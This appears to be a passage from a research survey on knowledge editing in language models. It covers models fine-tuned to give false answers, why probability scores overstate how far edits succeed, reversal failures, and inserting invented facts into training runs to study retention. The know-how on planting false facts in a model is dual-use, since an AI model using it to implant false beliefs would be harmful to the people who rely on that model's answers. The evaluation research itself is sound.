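*Misinformation Without Triggers* (October 2026) reports a sharper contrast in models that learned false answers through further training. Two small models gave the false answer on all 55 test prompts, including 11 that stated the truth. But the larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave the true answer to 10 of 11 reversed questions. It also chose the truth on 9 of 11 multiple-choice questions and rejected all 11 false statements. A tester who used only the original prompts would have concluded from either likelihoods or written answers that the false facts had replaced the true ones. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) argues more generally that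 testers cannot verify from the output text whether an edit has replaced the old knowledge inside the model.

Some studies now judge edits by what the model writes instead of comparing probabilities. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for every edit, checking the reply for both the new and the old answer. This also reveals edits that removed the old answer without installing the new one.

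### From small experiments to large models

A small experiment is enough to show that a score can mislead. GRACE's success rate fell from 100% with teacher forcing to 0.8% with free generation. Measuring how often this happens in a larger model requires a test on that model.

A causal finding is more likely to hold elsewhere if the same effect appears in different settings. Berglund and colleagues trained existing models further on short artificial sentences, which differs from how models normally learn. But the models' failure to reverse facts hardly changed between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, and they note that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch. Ordinary training text states popular facts many times and in both directions, so a large model can answer the reverse question without inferring anything. Its success therefore doesn't show that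 the failure has gone away.

Forgetting rates measured in one training setup don't apply well to another. When Chang and colleagues processed a sixteenth as much text per step, they estimated that the gain on repeated sentences would vanish after about 3 billion tokens instead of 105 billion. Much of the difference arises because smaller steps change the weights more often for the same amount of text. Developers of commercial models rarely publish such settings, so outsiders can't use these figures to work out how long a commercial model retains a fact.

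The most direct remedy is to run the experiments inside larger training runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single training run, using models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The experiments altered 1.8% of the training tokens, and the model's final loss on ordinary text was 2.610, compared with 2.609 without the changes. A developer could insert invented facts into a much larger run in the same way, then use likelihood probes and written answers to track the model's knowledge of those facts through instruction tuning. Neither this experiment nor Chang and colleagues' covers that stage.
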